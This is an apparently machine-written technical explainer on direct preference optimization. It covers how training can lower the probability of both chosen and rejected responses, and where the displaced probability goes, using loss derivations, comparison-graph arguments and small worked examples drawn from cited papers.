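# Where displaced probability mass goes after direct preference optimization

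## What DPO trains, and why lost probability must reappear

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has picked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning.

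As a side effect of DPO, the better response often becomes less probable during training, along with the worse one. A model's probabilities add up to one, so some other responses must become more probable. These may be paraphrases of the better response, or they may mean the opposite.

### Probabilities of tokens and of responses

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

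$$\pi(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Because all tokens share that denominator, no token's probability can change alone. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training lowers only the first token's logit until its probability is 0.2. The other two probabilities then rise to 0.6 and 0.2, keeping their three-to-one ratio. Real training rarely changes only one logit, so the freed probability need not spread in proportion.

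The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. A complete response finishes with a special token that marks its end, so responses of different lengths count as separate outcomes. Provided the model always stops eventually, the probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt sum to one. Since the products are tiny, researchers work with their natural logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and it is never above zero.

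### The loss

Before DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses by raising their log-probability. DPO starts from the resulting model and measures change against a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt and people mark the better one. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from another model. The better response is called the chosen response $y^+$, and the worse one is called the rejected response $y^-$.

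The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\hat r^+ - \hat r^-\right)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, commonly 0.1. The terms $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, computed from its probabilities under the two models. It is positive if the response is more probable under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference model and negative if it is less probable. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen response increases relative to that of the rejected response.

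This form comes out of the RLHF objective, which is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. The best possible model for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. That is what makes DPO cheap, because summing over all responses is impractical. It also removes the one term in which all the other responses appeared: for each pair, the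 loss contains two responses and no third.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, rearrange the expression inside $\sigma$ so that the point is plain:

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The second logarithm is constant during training, so the loss for a given pair depends only on the ratio between the two current probabilities. Multiplying both probabilities by the same factor does not change the loss.

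If a reference model gives the chosen response probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ starts at 0.693. Training could move the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.04, or to 0.2 and 0.01. Either way, their ratio rises from 4 to 20 and the loss drops to 0.616. But the total probability of all other responses falls from 0.5 to 0.16 in the first case and rises to 0.79 in the second. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the loss as optimizing a relative margin, with no direct constraint on absolute likelihoods or on how probability spreads over other outputs.

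The gradient of the loss seems at first to rule the bad case out. It is a weighted difference of two terms, and Rafailov and colleagues gave the natural reading in 2023: one term raises the likelihood of the chosen response and the other lowers that of the rejected response. But both terms act on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what one small training step on a single pair does. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation,

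$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) \approx C\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

with $C$ a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current gap. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, so the gap never narrows. The chosen response nevertheless loses probability whenever the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. If, say, $\|g^+\|^2 = 1$, $\|g^-\|^2 = 4$ and the inner product is 1.5, the chosen log-probability changes by $-0.5C$ and the rejected one by $-2.5C$. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which is the condition for a joint fall. With the sizes reversed, both probabilities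 can rise.

A model can therefore do well on the comparison that DPO trains without writing better responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures success by how often training shifts the probability ratio between two responses towards the preferred one. Wills, Li and colleagues note that both responses may lose probability while the ratio improves, so a high count does not establish better output.

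### Likelihood displacement, benign and catastrophic

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ be the parameters before and after training, and suppose that training reduced the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x)$$

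The definition covers only chosen responses, since DPO is meant to make rejected ones less likely. It also takes an average, so a dataset can show displacement even if many of its chosen responses became more likely. For a single pair, Razin and colleagues make the same comparison of the chosen response's log-probability before and after training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a stronger condition, in which the probabilities of both responses tend to go to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists likelihood displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods.

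The falls in log-probability can be very large. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) for 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. Between the first pass and the last, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6, as the loss requires, but a typical chosen response became more than $10^{26}$ times less probable. A thousand passes over so few pairs is extreme, but the log-probabilities moved in the familiar direction.

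Whether such a fall does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as preferable as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for example because they mean the opposite. Some cases fall between the two, such as when the probability goes to slightly worse responses.

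Benign displacement is easy to overlook when tracking the probability of a single string. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same finite probability. The probability of one wording therefore understates the probability of its meaning, and a chosen response can lose much of its probability to paraphrases while the substance of the model's answer stays the same.

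### How much probability moves

Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one before and after training, the changes sum to zero:

$$\sum_{y}\left[\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y\mid x) - \pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y\mid x)\right] = 0$$

If the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, the combined probability of all other responses must rise by the same amount. Cho and colleagues draw this conclusion and say that the probability moves to out-of-distribution responses, meaning responses unlike those in the training data. To test this, they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found that the summed probability of the two responses in a pair declined. This result supports a gain outside the pair, but it does not show that the responses that gained were unlike the training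 data. Some of the probability could have gone to a lightly reworded chosen response, which is unseen, meaning it appears in no training pair for the prompt, but is not out-of-distribution.

A large fall in a response's log-probability can free very little probability. A response with probability $p$ whose log-probability falls by $d$ frees $p(1-e^{-d})$, so a fall of 10 frees almost 0.9 if the response started at 0.9, and practically nothing if it started at $10^{-30}$. A response of 100 tokens whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.5 has a probability of $0.5^{100}$, or about 8 in $10^{31}$. If training reduced that to zero, all other responses together would gain only that amount, which nobody could detect by sampling from the model. The typical chosen response in Sasaki and Sato's run had a probability near $10^{-107}$ after the first pass, so its later fall of 61 in log-probability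 freed less than that.

For long answers, the shift matters mainly because an update on one response also changes the probability of many others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, studied this effect during SFT in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Because there are far too many possible responses to list, Ren tracked 14 types of response to each of 500 prompts. Rephrasings of the trained response first gained probability and later lost it, whereas ungrammatical strings of words lost it steadily. Ren explains the pattern by two opposing effects. Rephrasings gain probability because they are similar to the trained response, but normalization lowers the probability of every other response as the trained response gains. DPO also pushes down the rejected response, and this downward push extends to similar responses. Cho and colleagues also think the fall they measured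 probably extends to responses resembling the pair.

Changing the probability of a shared opening moves even more probability at once, because that probability is the total for all responses that begin with the opening. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of starting its answer to a dangerous request with "I cannot", and training lowers this to 0.6 without changing what follows. Every refusal with that opening loses only 0.4 in log-probability, which would hardly show on a training curve, but 0.3 of the total probability moves to answers that begin differently. The example is invented, but the pattern is common. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), refusals often start with a few stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and safety training changes the first few tokens of Llama and Gemma models much more than later ones.

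The DPO loss does not constrain the probability of an opening that the chosen and rejected responses share. Sasaki and Sato note that the two responses in a pair typically share many tokens, particularly near the start. If both begin with the same words, the probability of those words is a factor in both products and cancels from the ratio. The loss is therefore the same whether the opening has probability 0.9 or 0.1, as long as the probabilities of the later tokens don't change. Updates aimed at the later tokens can still change the opening's probability, because it depends on some of the same parameters.

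This bookkeeping is unnecessary for one-token answers because the opening is the whole response, the chosen answer may start with most of the probability, and the freed mass is large enough to measure directly. For example, when Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

We can work out with algebra which responses can gain probability while the loss still falls. Which ones do gain in a given training run also depends on the starting probabilities and on how the network's parameters tie one response to another, so finding out requires an analysis of the training process or an experiment. Whether those responses are worse than the chosen one has to be judged from what they say, not from their probabilities.

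## Three responses and one comparison: what the loss leaves undecided

Probability can leave a preference pair only if there is a third possible response. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example of the smallest such case, a prompt with three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The dataset contains a single pair, with $y_1$ chosen and $y_2$ rejected, so $y_3$ is never compared with either.

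| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimizer of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result of reward modelling and PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that the trained model gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{a}{b}\right) = \log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

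Training starts at $a=b$, where the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss is never negative, and it is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$. The policy (the model's distribution over responses) in the second row has $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, so its loss is $\log(1+0)=0$. The policy (1, 0, 0), which most people would want from this comparison, also has a loss of zero, and so does (0.001, 0, 0.999).

The change from the first row to the second is likelihood displacement. It is benign if $y_3$ paraphrases $y_1$ and catastrophic if $y_3$ is an insult, but the loss is the same in both cases.

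### What reward modelling and PPO can reach

Xu and colleagues compare DPO with the older route through a reward model. For the second stage of RLHF, developers have commonly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more probable. PPO subtracts a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each score. In the example this penalty is infinite for $y_3$, because the reference model gives it zero probability. The best policy for any reward reweights the reference probabilities, so the probability of $y_3$ stays at zero and PPO ends at (1, 0, 0).

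Their Theorem 4.1 generalizes the comparison. Let $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ be the set of policies that can result from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then maximizing the RLHF objective, and let $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ be the set of policies that minimize the DPO loss on the same data. Then $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$.

To prove the inclusion, we take a reward function that fits the data as well as possible and form its best policy. The implicit reward of that policy differs from the original reward only by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in each comparison, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward function's reward-model loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then fit the data better than the best-fitting reward function. The three-response example proves that the inclusion is strict, since (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes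 the DPO loss but is not the best policy for any reward function.

That last step depends only on the zero in the reference model. A softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability, so a real language model never gives a response zero probability. Suppose the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with $\beta=0.1$. A reward model could score $y_3$ 0.61 above $y_1$, and $y_2$ 5 below $y_1$. Its loss on the one comparison would be only 0.007, and the best policy for that reward would again be 0.1 for $y_1$, 0.9 for $y_3$ and practically nothing for $y_2$. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability and rewards can take any value, each policy has its own implicit reward and the two sets no longer differ. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 result that DPO's way of writing the reward does not restrict which reward models it can represent.

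So the theorem is weaker evidence for PPO than it first appears. Xu and colleagues say that a learned reward model may also overrate responses unlike its training data, and they trace the problem in both methods to the narrow range of responses in preference datasets. They see a practical advantage in PPO because the model generates new responses during training and the penalty applies to those too. DPO computes its log-ratios only for the responses in the dataset.

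### Comparisons as a graph

The same reasoning extends to any number of responses. We can represent the comparisons as a graph in which each possible response to a prompt is a node, and two nodes are joined if the dataset compares them. Statisticians use this graph to study the Bradley–Terry model. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the graph splits into groups with no comparisons between them, no amount of data can rank items from different groups.

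For DPO, each edge gives information about one probability ratio. If the data fix the ratios of A to B and B to C, they also fix the ratio of A to C. They don't fix ratios between responses in different connected parts of the graph. Multiplying all the probabilities in one part by the same factor changes none of the ratios in the loss, and the other parts can be rescaled to keep the total at one. If the graph has $k$ connected parts, their total probabilities can take any positive values that add up to one, so $k-1$ of these totals are free.

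Take six responses, A to F, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$. People prefer A to B in two votes out of three, B to C in two out of three, and D to E in three out of four. Nobody compares F. The DPO loss is lowest when the probability ratios match the votes:

$$(A,B,C) = s_1\left(\tfrac{4}{7},\tfrac{2}{7},\tfrac{1}{7}\right), \qquad (D,E) = s_2\left(\tfrac{3}{4},\tfrac{1}{4}\right), \qquad F = s_3$$

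The loss reaches this minimum whether the three unconnected parts have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every preference unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless because probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant. But three unconnected parts each have their own constant, and the sum fixes only one of them, leaving two undetermined.

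Many preference datasets have just one pair per prompt. With $N$ possible responses, the comparison graph then has $N-1$ parts, made up of the compared pair and $N-2$ single unseen responses, which leaves $N-2$ free shares. Xu's example is the case $N=3$. Drawing more responses per prompt can concentrate the comparisons on fewer edges. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) examines datasets built by drawing several responses and pairing the best with another. As the number of draws grows, pairing the best with the worst concentrates the comparisons on a single edge between the best and worst possible responses. If the best is instead paired with an independent draw, the graph approaches a star centred on the best response.

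The ratio between two responses can stay undecided even when they are in the same connected part. If A and C have each beaten B, and B has never won, the loss approaches its minimum as B's share goes to zero, whatever the ratio of A to C. A unique finite fit requires that, however the items are split into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Bong and Rinaldo give this condition, which goes back to Ford in 1957. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it in terms of arrows from winners to losers, which must form a path from every item to every other. One label on one pair never meets the condition. The count of $k-1$ free shares is therefore a minimum.

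### Contradictory labels and the null space

The loss still does not determine the policy when labels disagree. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also uses three responses, but with two labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other the reverse. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is lowest at $a=b$, where it equals $2\log 2$. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches this minimum. So does (0, 0, 1), if it is read as the limit of policies that give $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same tiny probability, since the ratio at (0, 0, 1) itself is zero divided by zero. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the undefined ratio in an earlier version of the example by using (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

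Both papers derive the result from linear algebra. Each comparison is a row vector $q$ with $+1$ in the chosen response's column, $-1$ in the rejected response's column and 0 elsewhere. These rows form a matrix $Q$. The loss depends on the model only through the product $Q(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so adding any vector $u$ in the null space of $Q$ (that is, with $Qu=0$) to $\log\pi$ does not change the loss.

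In the three-response example, the rows are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. Adding the null-space vector $u=(-\ln 4,-\ln 4,0)$ to the log-probabilities of the policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) lowers the first two probabilities to 0.1 each, so the total falls to 0.4. Adding a second null-space vector, $v=(0,0,\ln 4)$, raises $y_3$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and restores the total to one. For a single prompt, the null space consists of exactly the vectors that are constant on each connected part of the comparison graph, so this is the graph argument in another notation.

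Proposition 1 of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues gives the general result. If the null space contains a nonzero vector that involves only responses in the dataset, and every prompt has at least one response outside the dataset, then infinitely many minimizers of the loss put weight on responses outside the dataset. The paper calls these responses out-of-distribution, but the proof uses only the fact that they are unseen. A single comparison is enough to satisfy the first condition, since $(1,1,0)$ is in the null space of $(1,-1,0)$, although the paper describes this condition as the harder one and offers conflicting preferences as a way to satisfy it. Conflicting preferences add a minimum at finite log-probabilities, from which the construction can start.

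### Disjoint pairs and the role of $\beta$

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, drop both the zero in the reference model and the contradictory labels. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 says that at every global minimum of the DPO loss, and for any $\beta>0$,

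$$\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_i^+)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\theta}(y_i^-)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} \to \infty$$

for each pair $i$. The pairs share no responses, so training can widen each gap independently, and each term of the loss approaches zero only as its gap grows without limit.

Corollary 1 adds the assumption that every reference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimizer if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. With 1,000 disjoint pairs for one prompt, a policy could give each chosen response a probability of $10^{-9}$ and put the remaining 0.999999 on unseen responses. Fisch and colleagues describe this as an odd sort of overfitting, in which the model almost never produces anything like the good responses in its training set.

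One might expect $\beta$ to prevent this, since in RLHF it sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. It doesn't when the labels on a pair are unanimous. Let $u$ be the logarithm of the ratio above for one pair. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$, and its slope,

$$-\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta u}},$$

is negative at every finite $u$. A wider gap always lowers the loss, whatever the value of $\beta$.

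$\beta$ does change how fast the slope fades. Once training has made the chosen response 1,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model, the slope's magnitude is 0.033 with $\beta=0.1$ and 0.001 with $\beta=1$. With the larger value, the slope is steeper at the start but then nearly vanishes, so a run of limited length may stop closer to the reference model. In RLHF terms, the reward gap that best fits a unanimous label is infinite, and dividing it by $\beta$ leaves it infinite.

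When people disagree about which response is better, $\beta$ does affect the final probabilities. If $c_1$ people prefer the first response and $c_2$ the second, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's that minimizes the loss is the reference model's ratio times $(c_1/c_2)^{1/\beta}$. With three votes to one, that factor is 3 for $\beta=1$ and 59,049 for $\beta=0.1$. In both cases, the loss does not determine the share of probability that goes to unseen responses.

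All of these results describe which policies the loss permits, but gradient descent may never reach the worst of them. Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly close to practice, because datasets have few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are examples. But a language model uses shared parameters for all its responses rather than a separate one for each, and this links even responses that nobody has compared.

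*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends connectivity to such cases with a measure that is low if two scoring functions can nearly agree on all the compared pairs and still differ widely on the responses of interest. When each response has its own separate score, the measure is zero exactly when the comparison graph is disconnected. The paper computes it for linear reward models on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with UltraFeedback as the test data. It was positive but small for all four training datasets, ranging from 0.000085 for PKU-SafeRLHF to 0.0015 for SHP, a dataset of general preferences. Reward models trained on the two safety-related datasets, which had the lowest connectivity, ranked about 74% to 75% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78% for SHP and 82% for UltraFeedback. These reward models have one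 trainable layer. Letting all the parameters vary allows more scoring functions, which can lower the measure but not raise it.

### Terms that would settle the shares

Removing the freedom requires an extra term or a different loss. Hejna and colleagues multiply the log-probability of the rejected response by a constant between 0 and 1, so that shrinking both probabilities by the same factor raises the loss. Their loss favours (0.5, 0.5, 0) over (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) when the labels conflict, but it does not fix Xu's example, where $b=0$ still gives a loss of zero for any positive $a$.

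Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem likelihood underdetermination and trace it to a regularizer hidden in the DPO loss. They split the loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that penalizes differences in implicit reward between two responses. The second part needs no labels, so they can apply it to every pair of possible responses, which in effect connects the whole graph. If the resulting loss has an optimum, that optimum multiplies the reference probabilities of all unseen responses by the same factor. The factor is larger for responses the labels favour and smaller for those they disfavour. With reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, one comparison won by $y_1$, $\beta=1$, equal weight on all three responses and a regularizer of strength 2, solving their condition for the optimum gives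 probabilities of about 0.73, 0.12 and 0.15.

A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so Guo and colleagues merge the unseen ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. The regularizer therefore constrains the total probability of the unseen responses, but not how it is divided among them.

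## Small worlds where every response can be counted: what training does

Many policies minimize the DPO loss, but a training run moves towards only one of them. Which one depends on how the model's parameters link the probabilities of different responses. With only a few possible responses, we can track every probability, first with algebra and then in small neural networks.

### A separate logit for each response

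Suppose the model has one logit for each response to a prompt, and training can change each logit without affecting the others. The log-probability of a response is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. The chosen and rejected responses have the same denominator, so the gap between their log-probabilities is the gap between their logits, $z^+ - z^-$. A gradient step on the DPO loss therefore raises the chosen logit by $d=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)$, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount and leaves every other logit unchanged. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u$ is how much the gap has grown since training began.

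The step does change the denominator. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If $d$ is small, the logarithm of the denominator changes by about $d(p^+-p^-)$, and subtracting this from each logit's change gives

$$\Delta\log p^+ \approx d\,(1-p^++p^-), \qquad \Delta\log p^- \approx -d\,(1+p^+-p^-), \qquad \Delta\log p_{\text{unseen}} \approx d\,(p^--p^+)$$

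The first expression is always positive, so the chosen response always gains. This is true of large steps too. The exact update divides every probability by

$$N = p^+e^{d}+p^-e^{-d}+(1-p^+-p^-)$$

after multiplying the chosen one by $e^d$ and the rejected one by $e^{-d}$. Since $N$ is a weighted average of $e^d$, $e^{-d}$ and 1, it is smaller than $e^d$, and the chosen probability rises. Unseen responses all change by the same factor, $1/N$, and so keep their proportions to one another. They gain only if $p^-$ is more than $e^d$ times $p^+$.

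| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, before | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| After the logits move by 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Second example, before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After the logits move by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

In the first example, the chosen response ends up with nearly all the probability, including most of what the unseen response had. In the second, the rejected response starts with far more probability than the chosen one and loses 0.16, of which 0.10 goes to the chosen response and 0.06 to the unseen one.

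That gain in unseen probability is temporary. If training continues, the unseen probability peaks at 0.38 when the two logits have each moved by about 0.9, returns to 0.30 when they have moved by 1.8, and then shrinks towards zero as the chosen probability approaches one. So with independent logits, training leads towards (1, 0, 0) from any positive starting probabilities. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) from the three-response counterexample has the same loss, but this kind of training never approaches it.

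A model that generates text token by token gives the same result if it has a separate set of logits for every context. The gradients for the opening tokens that both responses share cancel. At the first token where the responses differ, the chosen response's token gains probability by the formula above, and training can only raise the probabilities of the tokens that follow it in that response. With one pair per prompt, both log-probabilities can therefore fall only if several responses or contexts share parameters. They do in GPT-2 Medium, where Sasaki and Sato saw both log-probabilities fall, and in every other language model.

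### One shared parameter is enough

The first example started with probabilities of 0.45 for the chosen response, 0.45 for the rejected one and 0.10 for the unseen one. The result is different if training can change only a single number $w$, which adds $w$ to the chosen logit, $2w$ to the rejected logit and nothing to the unseen one. The gap between the chosen and rejected logits then changes by $w-2w=-w$, so DPO can widen it only by making $w$ negative, which lowers both logits. At $w=-2$ the probabilities are 0.36, 0.05 and 0.59, and as $w$ falls further they approach (0, 0, 1). The loss and the starting probabilities are the same as before, but the mass moves to the unseen response instead of the chosen one.

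Real networks have many more parameters, but they can behave like this when the two responses have a lot in common. Yuan and colleagues analysed a model in which only the last layer is trainable. For one-word answers, both candidates depend on the same hidden state $h$ (the vector the network computes from the prompt), and each word has its own weights in the last layer. The logits are then independent, apart from a scaling by $\|h\|^2$. If the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ words, the inner product of the two gradients is $-\|h\|^2/M$. Because this is negative, the chosen word gains probability and the rejected one loses it.

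With longer answers, an update in one context can also change the model's predictions in another. Suppose the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected answer is "Negative sentiment". DPO pushes the logit of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". If the network represents the two contexts so similarly that each push acts on both, the larger push determines whether the logit rises or falls. For example, if "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push is proportional to $1-0.9=0.1$ and the downward push to $1-0.8=0.2$, so the logit falls in both contexts. Each additional word that the answers share after they diverge lowers the chosen answer's probability further, provided that the model is more confident of that word in the chosen answer. The probability that "sentiment" loses after "Positive" goes to other continuations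 of "Positive", so the displacement is probably benign in this case.

Yuan and colleagues' formula for the word that differs swaps the two probabilities, giving $1+p^+-p^-$ instead of the softmax's $1-p^++p^-$. Both expressions are positive, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion that this word gains probability. They tested the prediction in 2024 by training GPT-2 small to label short statements as positive or negative. The chosen answer's log-probability rose only when the answers were single words. It fell for "Positive sentiment" and fell further for "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". Using single-word answers doesn't guarantee a rise, though, because training a whole network also changes the hidden state.

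*Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for each token. A token of the chosen response loses probability if the gradient of its log-probability points against the gradient of the gap. The model's confidence in the token does not by itself determine whether this happens. Training on several pairs at once and using the common AdamW optimizer also change the actual update.

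An experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of the other pairs. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and unrelated responses barely changed in probability. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one gained noticeably. After one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one pair to affect others.

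According to their theorem, DPO does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. This is not quite right for a softmax, because the log-probability of an unseen response changes by $d(p^--p^+)$ even when the logits are independent. But long responses have such small probabilities that this change is practically zero, so any visible change in an unseen response's probability must come from shared parameters.

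### Mass on unseen responses in a small network

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested whether training would produce the kind of policy in their counterexample. They set up eight prompts and eight responses, where response 1 was the best answer to prompt 1, response 2 to prompt 2, and so on. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks. They randomly generated preference data that agreed with this ranking but covered only some of the possible comparisons for each prompt.

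DPO made some unseen responses more probable than they were under the reference model, in one case raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unseen responses high scores, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for departing from the reference model.

With independent logits, training can double an unseen response's probability only if the responses it pushes down started with more than half of the total probability. A network with shared layers has no such restriction, because a comparison for one prompt changes the weights the network uses for the other seven. The experiment shows that ordinary gradient descent can move mass to responses that nobody compared, which the theorem could not show. However, it is one small test with one highlighted number, and it provides little evidence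 about how often this happens.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, dispute the argument on two grounds. The first concerns the counterexample, where the unseen response has a reference probability of exactly zero. They prove that DPO training leaves such a response at zero. In their update rule, the change in a response's probability is

$$\Delta\pi_i=\gamma\,\pi_i\Big(w_i-\sum_j w_j\pi_j\Big)$$

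where $\gamma$ is a positive constant and $w_i$ measures how strongly the comparisons push response $i$ up or down. If $\pi_i=0$, the change is zero.

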